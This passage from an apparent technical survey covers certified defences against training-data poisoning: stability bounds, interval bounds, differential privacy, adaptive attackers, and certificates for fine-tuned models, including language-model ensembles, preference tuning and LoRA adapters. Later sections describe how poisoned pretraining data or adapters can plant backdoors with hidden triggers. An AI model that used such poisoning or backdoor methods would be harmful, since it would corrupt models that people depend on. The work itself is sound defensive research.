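$$d_T\le\frac{2\alpha TLk}{N}\ \text{(convex)},\qquad d_T\le\frac{2Lk}{\gamma N}\ \text{(strongly convex)},$$

$$d_T\le\frac{2Lk}{\beta N}\big((1+\alpha\beta)^T-1\big)\ \text{(non-convex)}.$$

The table uses $L=\beta=1$, $N=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, with $\gamma=0.1$ in the strongly convex case. Its last column is $2\alpha TL$, an upper bound on the distance between any two runs, which they would reach by moving $\alpha L$ per step in opposite directions.

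| Steps | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.002 | 0.0032 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.02 | 27.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 × 10³⁸ | 200 |

From step 97 onwards, the non-convex bound is looser than the trivial bound. It assumes that the two runs always separate along the direction in which the loss curves downwards most steeply. Two runs on either side of a ridge do separate this way for a while, but real training runs probably don't do so for long.

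In the earlier one-parameter example, interval subtraction gave a growth factor of 1.1, which is this same non-convex factor, $1+\alpha\beta$, although the loss there is strongly convex. The stability argument uses the correct factor of 0.9 and gives exactly the true radius. On the three-parameter bowl, every step multiplies all distances by at most 0.99. The corners of the starting cube lie $\sqrt3$ from the minimum, so after 100 steps no parameter can be more than 0.63 from zero. The true maximum is 0.49, while redrawing the box after every exact step gave a bound of 2,200.

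### A ball against a box

Logistic regression, a linear model with a sigmoid output and the cross-entropy loss, is convex. If every input, including those the attacker inserts, has length at most 1, counting a constant entry for the bias, then the gradient $(p-y)x$ gives $L=1$ and $\beta=\tfrac14$. After 100 steps on 10,000 examples with $\alpha=1$, ten replacements can move the parameters by at most 0.2, which moves the logit of a test input of length 1 by at most 0.2. This certifies every prediction whose clean probability lies outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, with no computation beyond ordinary training.

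Interval bounds on the parameters are much looser on this problem. No gradient entry exceeds 1, so we can set the clipping level $\kappa$ to 1 without changing training. The floor for replacement attacks then makes every parameter's interval at least 0.2 wide. For an image of 784 equal pixels with Euclidean norm 1, the logit's interval is at least 5.6 wide, compared with 0.4 from the stability bound.

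The difference comes from the shape of the set. Stability bounds the total distance the parameters can move, which gives a ball, while a box bounds each parameter separately, so all of them can reach their limits together. Within a ball of radius $r$, the output of a linear model on an input $x$ changes by at most $r\|x\|_2$. Within a box whose sides are $2s$ long, it changes by up to $s\|x\|_1$, and $\|x\|_1$ can be $\sqrt d$ times as large as $\|x\|_2$ when there are $d$ features. A box is better when the attack affects parameters unequally. For example, if a feature is zero in every training example and the attacker can only remove examples, its weight cannot move, so its interval is a single point, but the ball still allows that weight to move by up to $r$. Since both sets are sound, a defender can use their intersection.

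The stability bound also holds for every dataset, so it can be applied repeatedly. If replacing one example moves the model by at most 0.02, replacing ten moves it by at most 0.2, because the bound also holds for the nine datasets in between. AGT and FullCert bound the result only for the given dataset, so their bounds cannot be added up in this way. But the stability bound is pessimistic, because $L$ has to be at least the norm of the largest gradient that any example could produce.

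For convex losses, we can make this bound less pessimistic by swapping the roles of the two runs. We add and subtract the poisoned gradient at $\theta_t$. The argument then requires that the poisoned step not increase distance, which holds because every allowed dataset gives a convex loss. The other term compares gradients at the clean parameters, which we can measure during training. In the logistic example, if the clean gradients are never longer than 0.05, removing ten examples moves the model by at most 0.01 instead of 0.2. The bound for replacing examples improves only by a factor of about two, because an inserted example can still have a gradient of length 1.

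### What changes with random sampling

Hardt and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent that uses one example per step. Their measure is uniform stability. A training algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ that differ in one example,

$$\sup_z\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(M(\mathcal D);z)-\mathcal L(M(\mathcal D');z)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

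where $\mathcal L(\theta;z)$ is the loss of parameters $\theta$ on a test example $z$ and the average runs over the algorithm's random choices. They proved that $\varepsilon$ also bounds the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data. For convex losses they obtained

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t,$$

and $2L^2/(\gamma N)$ for strongly convex ones, if training uses a constant learning rate and keeps the parameters inside a fixed region. The second factor $L$ converts a distance between parameters into a difference in loss.

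These formulas bound the average distance over the random sampling, not the distance in every run, although they look like the full-batch bounds. At each step, the algorithm picks the changed example with probability $1/N$, so the bound on the expected distance grows by $2\alpha L/N$. After 100 steps on a dataset of 10,000 examples, about 99% of runs have never used the changed example, so their distance is zero. In the other 1%, the distance can be $2\alpha L$ or more.

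Averaging over runs is reasonable for generalisation, where nobody deliberately picks a bad run, but a poisoner who knows the data order will deliberately cause one. With $\alpha=0.1$, $L=1$ and a convex loss, ten poisoned examples add at most 0.02 to the expected distance over 100 steps. If the attacker can place all ten among the 100 examples used in training, the distance can reach 2.

Over complete passes through the data, each example appears exactly once per pass, so $k$ changed examples add at most $2\alpha Lk$ per pass in any order, which equals the average. If the learning rate falls during training, the attacker does better by poisoning the examples used early. For fixed randomness, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give the bound $2L^2\sum_{t:\,i_t=i}\alpha_t$, which sums the learning rates over only the steps that use the replaced example $i$.

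The non-convex theorem depends on the averaging much more heavily. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that $\alpha_t\le c/t$, and gives

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{N-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac1{\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

In the proof, the changed example usually appears late, when the learning rate is already small, so the two runs have little time to separate. With $L=\beta=c=1$ and 10,000 steps on 10,000 examples, the average change in loss is at most 0.028. But if the attacker's example comes first, the runs can be 2 apart after one step, and the remaining factors $1+1/t$ multiply to about 5,000. The resulting distance bound of 10,000 does not constrain a loss that never exceeds 1. The theorem helps to explain why neural networks generalise, but it does not protect against a poisoner who controls or knows the order of the examples.

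### Losses with kinks

A convex loss with a kink can push two runs apart even when both use the same data. With the loss $|\theta|$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the points 0.01 and $-0.01$ move to $-0.09$ and 0.09, so their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18. The hinge loss has such a kink. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that convexity still limits the damage. The squared distance grows by at most $4\alpha^2L^2$ per step, apart from the effect of the changed examples. For $k$ changed examples and full-batch training, their main lemma gives

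$$d_T\le2\alpha L\sqrt T+\frac{4\alpha TLk}{N}.$$

With the numbers from the table, this bound is 2.04 after 100 steps, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss. Nearly all of it comes from the $\sqrt T$ term, which does not depend on $N$, so collecting more clean data would barely reduce it. Bassily and colleagues constructed losses for which gradient descent is this unstable, up to a constant factor. Their construction needs at least $\min(T,1/\alpha^2)$ parameters, which is only 100 here. Their upper bounds for full-batch training and for a fixed data order hold with certainty, so they apply to a worst-case attacker, unlike the bounds of Hardt and colleagues, which hold on average.

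Rounding can have a similar effect. If a computer stores parameters on a grid, two nearly equal values can round to different grid points. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) proves that with one parameter and grid spacing $\Delta$, stochastic gradient descent on a smooth convex loss has uniform stability of at most $(2\alpha L+\Delta)LT/N$, which approaches the usual bound as $\Delta$ shrinks. In other cases, the instability can grow with $T^2$ even within a single pass, so very low-precision training would need its own analysis.

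### Finding the constants for a neural network

The formulas are simple because they assume that $L$ and $\beta$ are already known. A ReLU network has no finite $\beta$, since its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Its gradients also grow with its weights, so $L$ is finite only if the weights stay within known limits. Smooth activation functions remove the jumps, but $L$ and $\beta$ still have to hold at every point that a run could reach.

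Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report that analytical bounds on stability are vacuous even for small networks. Researchers can instead numerically estimate the constants that limit how steep and how curved the loss can be, but the result is not a proof because an estimate may be too low. AGT and FullCert need neither constant because they bound the gradients directly over the current parameter region, though that region may become uselessly large.

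Hardt and colleagues point out that any rule limiting the length of each gradient, such as clipping, gives a value for $L$. However, the convex bound also requires that a step never increase the distance between two parameter vectors, and clipping can break this property. For example, with the convex loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+100\,\theta_2^2)$ and a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step reduces the distance between the points $(10,0)$ and $(11,0.3)$ from 1.044 to 0.99. If we first clip both gradients to length 1, the distance grows to 1.048. The non-convex bound still holds, because clipping by length never increases the difference between two gradients, but that bound grows very rapidly.

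Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, slows the bound's growth. Hardt and colleagues show that a decay rate of $\mu$ replaces $\beta$ with $\beta-\mu$ in the expansion factor. In the table's non-convex example, $\mu=0.5$ reduces the bound after 100 steps from 27.6 to 0.52, and $\mu=1$ reduces it to 0.02. To make the bound this small, the decay rate has to be about as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss, which is far more than engineers normally use. Too much decay leaves a model that barely fits the data.

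### When the defence itself is unstable

Some defences discard gradients that look suspicious, and the stability argument shows a cost of doing this. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, consider training across $n$ computers (not the budget here), of which $f$ hold poisoned data. A central server averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best with one another. Each computer has $m$ examples. For convex smooth losses, replacing one honest example changes the loss by at most

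$$2\alpha L^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right).$$

With 15 computers, one of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples on each, the term containing $f$ is 1,000 times as large as the other term. Boudou and colleagues prove that this extra instability is unavoidable for their rule, up to a constant factor.

Suppose three computers have gradients 0, $-L$ and slightly less than $L$, and the server averages the two closest gradients, which are 0 and the positive one. If one of the $m$ examples on the computer with gradient 0 changes so that that computer's gradient becomes $-L/m$, the closest pair is now the two negative gradients, and the server averages those instead. Changing one honest example has reversed the direction of training, whereas it would barely have changed a plain average of all three gradients.

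This result concerns generalisation under poisoning. It compares two runs with the same attackers and slightly different honest data, so it does not bound the distance from a clean model to a poisoned one.

Attackers can do more harm if they control computers instead of just data, because they can then send any vector and react to the messages they see. When they control at least a third of the computers, Boudou and colleagues show that the extra term can be of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With seven bad computers out of 15, this expression equals 2.6, while the one for poisoned data equals 0.9. In simulations with 15 computers, the reactive attack also did more damage when fewer than a third were bad, but nobody has proved that the gap in that range is more than a constant factor.

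### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy is stability of the output's distribution instead of its position, and noise converts one kind of stability into the other. If one replacement moves the final parameters by at most $r$, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation

$$\frac{r\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

to each parameter makes the result $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private for $\epsilon<1$. In the logistic example, one replacement moves the parameters by 0.02, so $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ require noise of about 0.19. As Bassily and colleagues note, bounds on the stability of gradient descent have been crucial for designing private algorithms for convex problems.

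The group form of the privacy inequality, given earlier, is itself a guarantee against poisoning. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ replacements multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. Suppose there are two classes, and 5% of models trained on clean data misclassify a given test input. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the probability of the wrong class stays below one half for up to 23 replacements, so a majority vote over many training runs gives the same answer. With $\epsilon=1$, this holds for only two replacements. The inequality also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon=0.1$, ten replacements can raise an expected test error of 2% to at most 5.4%.

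To certify a single prediction, a defender has to estimate how often private training produces a model that predicts each class. This means training many models with fresh noise, so the certificate also depends on a statistical confidence level. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) credit Xie and colleagues (2022) with observing that privacy gives statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

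The usual private training method needs neither convexity nor $\beta$. It clips the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step, so the privacy analysis works for any network. For large non-convex models, this makes differential privacy more practical than a ball or a box, although the noise reduces accuracy.

### Attackers who adapt during training

When a company keeps training a model on feedback from its users, an attacker can watch the model change and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. The stability bounds for plain averaging hold against such an attacker. Each step of the recursion assumes the worst $k$ examples for the current parameters, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker chose them in advance. The interval rules of Sosnin and colleagues also hold, because their induction covers any allowed change to each batch. The bounds in the first AGT paper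 seem to hold against an adaptive attacker limited to $n$ examples per batch, although Bose and colleagues class the paper among certificates for non-adaptive attackers.

Neither method suits training that never stops, because the convex distance bound grows with every step and boxes usually grow much faster. Bose and colleagues bound the attacker's average success over an unlimited run. At each step the learner receives one example, which is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker sees the current parameters $\theta$ and picks the poisoned example $z$ from an allowed set, and the learner moves to new parameters $\theta'$. This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend on the current state and chance.

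Let $J(\theta)$ be the harm at parameters $\theta$. Bose and colleagues prove that for any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average harm is at most

$$B=\sup_{\theta,z}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]+J(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

Their proof uses linear programming duality, but there is also a short direct argument when $\lambda$ is bounded. By the definition of $B$, the harm at step $t$ is at most $B+\lambda(\theta_t)-\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta_{t+1})]$. If we average this over many steps, all the $\lambda$ terms cancel except the first and last, whose contribution vanishes as the run gets longer. We can think of $\lambda(\theta)$ as harm that the attacker has stored in the parameters for later.

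Suppose a learner estimates an average by $\theta'=0.9\,\theta+0.1\,z$. Every clean example is 0, and 5% of examples are poisoned with values between $-1$ and 1. The harm is $\theta^2$. Choosing $\lambda(\theta)=7.47\,\theta^2$ gives the bound $B\approx0.0064$. An attacker who always sends 1 causes harm of 0.005, so the bound is within 30% of what a real attack achieves. With $\lambda(\theta)=5.26\,\theta^2+0.47\,|\theta|$, the bound falls to 0.005. Always sending 1 is therefore the best possible attack, and the attacker gains nothing here by watching the parameters.

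The function $\lambda$ resembles a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (2026) applies the same idea to the squared distance between two runs and recovers a stability bound for strongly convex losses. Its proof requires a learning rate of at most $\gamma/\beta^2$, a stricter limit than the $1/\beta$ of Hardt and colleagues.

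Bose and colleagues restricted $\lambda$ to quadratic functions so that a solver could find the best one. They did this for estimating means and for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and weight decay. On pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certificate. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the amount of weight decay, tuning on some pairs of digits and testing on another pair.

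In the experiment closest to language-model training, Bose and colleagues trained a linear model to predict human ratings of chatbot answers from features extracted by a fixed pretrained network. Poor settings left this model vulnerable, and the certificates and the attacks identified the same settings as poor. The guarantee limits average harm over time, so an attacker could still cause a short spell of much worse behaviour. It also requires knowledge of the clean data's distribution, which a defender has to approximate from similar tasks. They leave deep networks to future work.

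## Certifying fine-tuning on top of a frozen pretrained model

The rating model that Bose and colleagues certified uses a common arrangement in which a network already trained on a large dataset stays frozen, and engineers train only a small part on top of it for a new task. Interval bounds suit this arrangement much better than they suit training from scratch.

A frozen weight has an interval of zero width. If the attacker also can't change an example's input, ordinary arithmetic through the frozen layers gives the example's features $\varphi$ exactly. These features are the same at every step, so they can be computed once and stored, however large the frozen network is. Only the trained layers' intervals widen. These layers have few parameters, so a box discards fewer relations between parameters, and they start from useful features, so they need few steps. FullCert benefited from a pretrained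 start for the same reason. If only the last layer is trained, the usual losses are also convex.

### Label flips in a logistic last layer

Suppose the last layer gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(w\cdot\varphi)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $w$ holds the trained weights. With the cross-entropy loss, one example's gradient is

$$g=\big(\sigma(w\cdot\varphi)-y\big)\,\varphi.$$

The label $y$ appears in the gradient only in the term $-y\varphi$. Whatever $w$ is, flipping the label from 1 to 0 adds exactly $\varphi$ to the gradient, and flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts $\varphi$. For example, suppose $\varphi=(0.6,0.8)$, $y=1$, and earlier poison could have left $w\cdot\varphi$ anywhere in $[-1,1]$. The gradient's first entry then lies in $[-0.44,-0.16]$. Flipping the label to 0 shifts this interval up by 0.6, to $[0.16,0.44]$.

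In an unfrozen network, a flip still changes the error signal at the output by 1, but backpropagation multiplies this change by the weights of the later layers. Those weights are uncertain, so the harm from a flip grows with the harm from earlier flips.

With at most $n$ flips in a batch of $b$ examples, the average gradient at any given $w$ moves by at most $nR/b$, where $R$ is the length of the longest feature vector. This needs no clipping. Since the loss is convex, a step with $\alpha\le8/R^2$ cannot push two runs apart, so after $T$ steps the poisoned weights $\tilde w$ satisfy

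$$\|w-\tilde w\|_2\le\frac{\alpha TnR}{b}.$$

This is half the stability bound for replacing examples, because a replacement can change a gradient by up to $2R$.

Interval training gives looser bounds because it passes the uncertainty in $w$ through the sigmoid again at every step. The table shows each method's bound on how far ten flips per batch of 10,000 could move a logit, with $\alpha=1$. It assumes that all feature vectors have length 1 and the same absolute entries, and that the clean predictions stay at 50%, where the sigmoid is steepest.

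| Steps | Distance bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 37.5 |

Intervals are good enough for a few training steps. For longer training of a logistic last layer on clean features, the distance bound is better and takes almost no extra computation.

The exact answer is still hard to find when the pretrained model is frozen, because a last layer is a linear classifier and the hardness result of Gupta and colleagues still applies. They instead get a lower bound by partitioning the data and an upper bound from a modified training procedure.

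### When the attacker can change the inputs

A change to an input passes through the frozen layers and changes the features by some vector $\eta$. If the predicted probability moves from $p$ to $p'$, the gradient changes by

$$(p-y)\,\eta+(p'-p)(\varphi+\eta).$$

The term $(p-y)\,\eta$ is close to zero when the model already predicts the right label. The rest depends on $w$ through $p'$, so here earlier poison can make later poison more harmful.

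The larger problem is usually the size of $\eta$. Even when the weights have zero width, an input interval can widen as it passes through the layers, and a deep network can turn a tiny change to an image into a wide range of possible features. Sosnin and colleagues therefore pretrained their image classifier with a method that makes its outputs less sensitive to small input changes.

### Retinal scans

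Sosnin and colleagues tested fine-tuning on OCTMNIST, a dataset of 97,477 retinal scans with one normal class and three abnormal ones. The task was to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. They pretrained a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units on every class except the rarest, Drusen, which consists of scans with deposits under the retina. They then froze the convolutional layers and retrained the end of the network on batches of 6,000 scans, of which 3,000 showed Drusen. Only the Drusen scans could be poisoned.

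The natural benchmark is the accuracy of the pretrained model, since a hospital that distrusts the new data could simply skip the fine-tuning. As long as certified accuracy stays above this benchmark, fine-tuning is guaranteed to help. The guarantee ran out at these budgets:

- With changes to the inputs only, the bound fell below the benchmark once the attacker could move about 500 scans per batch by more than $\epsilon=0.02$.
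- With label flips only, it took about 600 flips per batch, which is 20% of the Drusen scans.
- With arbitrary changes to both inputs and labels, the bounds were weaker.

Sosnin and colleagues also tried a real attack, labelling a random subset of the Drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the certified bounds.

Two details of the experiment are unclear. The main text describes batches that are half Drusen, while an appendix gives a mix of 70% old data and 30% new. With the appendix's mix, 600 flips would be a third of the new scans in each batch. Sosnin and colleagues also say in one place that they trained only the final dense layer and in another that they trained the final dense layers. If they trained only the output layer, the loss was convex and the argument about label flips applies directly, but the loss was not convex if they also trained the layer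 of 100 units.

The learning rate schedule probably contributed a lot to the result. The rate starts at 0.05 and decays as $0.05/(1+5t)$. If $t$ counts steps, the rates over two passes through the data sum to about 0.09, more than half of it from the first step. The parameters are still known exactly at that step, so most of the learning happened before the bounds had any width from earlier steps to amplify.

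The backdoor certificate was much weaker, with certified accuracy already below 50% at a test-time change of 0.009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than two grey levels, compared with about five for the training-time limit of 0.02. The difference makes sense because a poisoned training scan shares its batch with thousands of others, while a trigger directly affects the prediction.

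Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to test-time changes. But the bounds may just be loose, and they note that a tighter test-time verification method could give stronger guarantees.

### Steering angles

The second fine-tuning experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a road image. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained it on five videos from the Udacity self-driving dataset. They froze its four convolutional layers and retrained its dense layers (100, 50 and 10 units) on a sixth video with difficult lighting. The attacker could change the recorded steering angles of up to $n$ images per batch by up to $\nu$.

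Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The certified error rose with $n$, at a rate that depended strongly on $\nu$. One example, shown with the resulting range of steering predictions, uses $n=300$ and $\nu=0.01$ with batches of 10,000.

With several trained layers the loss isn't convex, so freezing the other layers helps the bounds less than in the logistic case. The attack was also weak. For squared error, moving a label by $\nu$ changes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output by exactly $2\nu$. With 300 poisoned images in a batch of 10,000 and $\nu=0.01$, the average gradient therefore moves by at most 0.0006 times the largest derivative of the output with respect to the parameter. Training was very short too, since two passes over the 31,573 images take at most eight steps. If the learning rate decays at every step, the first step accounts for about 80% of the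 sum of the learning rates.

### Fine-tuned language models

The same approach extends to a classifier on top of a language model. Wicker and colleagues bounded a film-review classifier trained on GPT-2 features, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker have since applied AGT to classification heads on modern large language models to bound generalisation.

Engineers often adapt language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains more than the last layer. It keeps each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a product $BA$ of two narrow trained matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 32,768 trained numbers instead of about 4.2 million. But computing the bounds would require multiplying two uncertain matrices, $B$ and $A$, and if every layer has an adapter, the features are no longer fixed.

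Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid these products by extending Deep Partition Aggregation. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each part of the data and let the copies vote on every token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. Each copy votes given the text the ensemble has agreed on so far, which keeps the certificate valid as the answer gets longer.

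Their largest test concerned software agents that call external tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The maximum possible with 500 copies voting is 250, so the vote was nearly unanimous.

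As with Deep Partition Aggregation, the guarantee against replacements is about half as large. The ensemble chose the correct tool in only 67% of cases, so some of the certificates probably apply to wrong tool choices.

Freezing more of the model made these certificates weaker. When Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers and trained adapters only in the last three, the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Training fewer layers reduces uncertainty in parameter bounds, but voting needs the copies to agree, and copies that had learned the task less well agreed less often. Running all 500 copies one after another took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, but freezing the early layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster.

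Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. They used only 20 parts, so a plain vote can withstand at most nine changes. The table shows the share of test prompts for which poisoning could not change the first token of the answer. The run-off method adds a second vote between the two leading tokens.

| Model | Plain vote, 5 changes | Run-off, 5 changes | Plain vote, 9 changes | Run-off, 9 changes |
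|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70% | 96% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 91% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67% | 95% | 23% | 54% |

The guarantee covers only a short stretch of text. With five changes and a run-off, the certified part of an answer averaged three to five tokens. Ruling out one particular harmful answer is easier than ruling out every change of wording, and for that narrower goal the certified part averaged eight to nine tokens even with nine changes.

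Real attacks did much less damage than these small budgets would allow. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention chosen topics or companies, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against the ensemble.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee for a method that adjusts a language model in rounds, using the preferences of many users. If an attacker controls $m$ preferences per round, the probability that the final model changes is at most

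$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}},$$

where $s$ is the number of users or examples. The letter $b$ is most naturally the number of rounds. With a million users, ten rounds and ten poisoned preferences in each, the bound is about 8%. The guarantee improves only with the square root of $s$, so an attacker who controls a fixed share of the users eventually defeats it.

### Adapting a model with a handful of examples

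Some methods adapt a pretrained model without gradient steps. CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common feature space, can classify a new image by comparing its features with those of a few labelled examples, called the support set. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify this kind of classifier in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*. Their method, LeFCert, computes the distances from the new image to each class's support images, discards the few largest and smallest, and averages the rest.

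Suppose a class has five support images at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the method discards one distance at each end. It averages the remaining 2, 3 and 4 to get a score of 3. An attacker who replaces one image can lower the score to 2, by turning the 5 into a 0, or raise it to 4, by turning the 1 into a huge number. The score therefore lies in $[2,4]$ whatever the poisoned image looks like. An attacker who replaces two images can push the score as high as they like, so the method has to discard at least as many distances at each end as there are poisoned images in the class.

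LeFCert also compares the image with the text of each class name, which the attacker can't change by poisoning the support set. Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% on Tiered-ImageNet with three poisoned support images, compared with 70% for FCert, an earlier trimmed-average method that ignores the text.

### What if the pretrained model is not clean?

All these certificates require that the attacker had no influence on pretraining, because the induction behind parameter bounds starts from parameters that are the same for every allowed dataset. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the data for both pretraining and fine-tuning may be untrustworthy, but their experiments certify only fine-tuning.

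Even if somebody poisoned the pretraining data, it remains true that no allowed change to the fine-tuning data would change this particular network's prediction. But a cleanly pretrained network might have made a different one. Suppose the poison caused the frozen layers to give every scan with a small mark in one corner the features of a healthy eye. The last layer would then classify marked scans of diseased eyes as healthy by a wide margin, and this wrong diagnosis could be certified as stable against hundreds of label flips.

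A backdoor certificate offers some protection, because it passes all the allowed versions of the test input through the actual frozen weights. If one of those versions contains the planted trigger, the certificate correctly fails. But Sosnin and colleagues allowed only tiny changes to each pixel, which excludes a visible mark like the traffic cone.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Ghitu and Wicker start all 500 copies from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model can reach every copy. They say that their preference-tuning certificates cover only the preference data. LeFCert depends just as heavily on CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions. Ghitu and Wicker cite earlier work that planted backdoors in models of this type by corrupting as little as 0.01% of the training data.

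Extending the certificate to pretraining would require computing parameter bounds through every pretraining step. The frozen weights would then be intervals instead of fixed values, so the features would be intervals too, and most of the advantages of freezing would disappear.

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and many users merge them into a model after only a quick check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in such adapters. A developer who trains a last layer on top of a downloaded adapter can certify that layer against poison in their own data, but not against poison in the data used to train the adapter.

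## The same bounds for data deletion, privacy, bias and generalisation

The theorem behind parameter bounds requires only a set of datasets that training might have used, and it assumes nothing about an attacker. The bounds hold for every model those datasets could produce. We can use the same algorithm for problems unrelated to poisoning by choosing a different set.

### Deleting someone's data

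European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a trained model may have memorised some of that data. The safest response is to retrain without the deleted records, but this is expensive for a large model. Researchers use two definitions of successful "unlearning". Exact unlearning requires the updated model to be identical to one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Approximate unlearning only requires the two to be statistically similar. If $U$ is the procedure that updates the model after a request to delete example $x$, then for every set $S$ of parameters

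$$\Pr[U(x,\mathcal D,M(\mathcal D))\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(\mathcal D\setminus x)\in S],$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped.

AGT certifies individual predictions instead. If a company trains with the removal rule and a budget of $n$, a prediction certified as stable would stay the same after retraining without any $n$ of the examples, as long as the seed, the settings and the order of the remaining data don't change. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a service could use this to stay online while deletion requests accumulate. The company doesn't need to know in advance who will ask, because the certificate holds for any choice of $n$ examples. It answers certified queries and retrains before request $n+1$. It could also compute bounds for several budgets, such as 10, 50 and 100, and always use the smallest one that covers the requests received so far, which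 would certify more queries early on.

This satisfies neither definition of unlearning. Exact unlearning fails because the company has kept the original model, not the retrained one. Approximate unlearning also fails if the seed is fixed. Training on the full data and training without $x$ then each give a single parameter vector with probability 1. If the two vectors differ, we can take $S$ to contain only the one from the full data, and the inequality becomes $1\le e^{\epsilon}\cdot 0$, which is false for every $\epsilon$.

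The certificate covers only the predicted labels. Anyone who obtains the weights can still look for traces of the deleted records, and any confidence scores the service shows may differ from those a retrained model would give. Declining uncertified queries also reveals something about the deleted records, because whether a query is certified depends on parameter bounds that the company computed with those records included. This is true even though each label the service releases is the one the retrained model would give.

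The certificates could also protect services that use SISA, an unlearning method that trains an ensemble on disjoint parts of the data and retrains only the model whose part contained the deleted record. That model goes offline while it retrains, so an attacker could shut the service down by sending many deletion requests. With ten models and requests that land at random, it takes about 29 requests on average to hit all ten. If the certificates let each model keep answering through 50 deletions, the attacker needs 51 hits on every model, which takes about 625 requests. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* gives the number as on the order of $kd\log(kd)$ for $d$ models that each withstand $k$ deletions. For large $k$ it is closer to $kd$, which is 500 here.

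Deletion is easier to certify than replacement. In the experiments of Wicker and colleagues, certificates for deletion reached budgets up to five times as large as those for privacy on retinal scans, and about twice as large on film reviews. The researchers also tested the method on predicting customer default from 5.5 million American Express records. Certifying 95% of a four-layer network's test predictions at a budget of 50 required batches of more than a million examples, which leaves about five steps in one pass through the data. Wicker and colleagues explicitly ignored how such batches would affect the model's accuracy.

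### Adding noise to predictions

Private prediction adds noise to each answer instead of to the training updates. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the service computes the model's label $f$, adds a random number $z$, and releases 1 if $f+z>0.5$ and 0 otherwise.

The simplest method adds noise in proportion to the global sensitivity, the largest change in the output between any two datasets that differ in one example. For a 0-or-1 label this sensitivity is 1, so Laplace noise with scale $1/\epsilon$ makes the answer $\epsilon$-private. This is more noise than most queries need. If an input lies far from the decision boundary, no single person's data would change its label.

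The local sensitivity measures the largest change between the actual dataset and its neighbours, and it is zero for such an input. But we can't simply add noise in proportion to it, because the amount of noise would then give away information about the data. Smooth sensitivity solves this by also looking at datasets further away and discounting them by distance:

$$\mathrm{SS}^{\beta}=\max_{n\ge1}\,e^{-\beta n}A^n.$$

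Here $A^n$ is the largest local sensitivity among all datasets within $n$ replacements of the actual one. Adding Cauchy noise with scale $6\,\mathrm{SS}^{\beta}/\epsilon$ gives $\epsilon$-privacy if $\beta\le\epsilon/6$. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the Laplace distribution.

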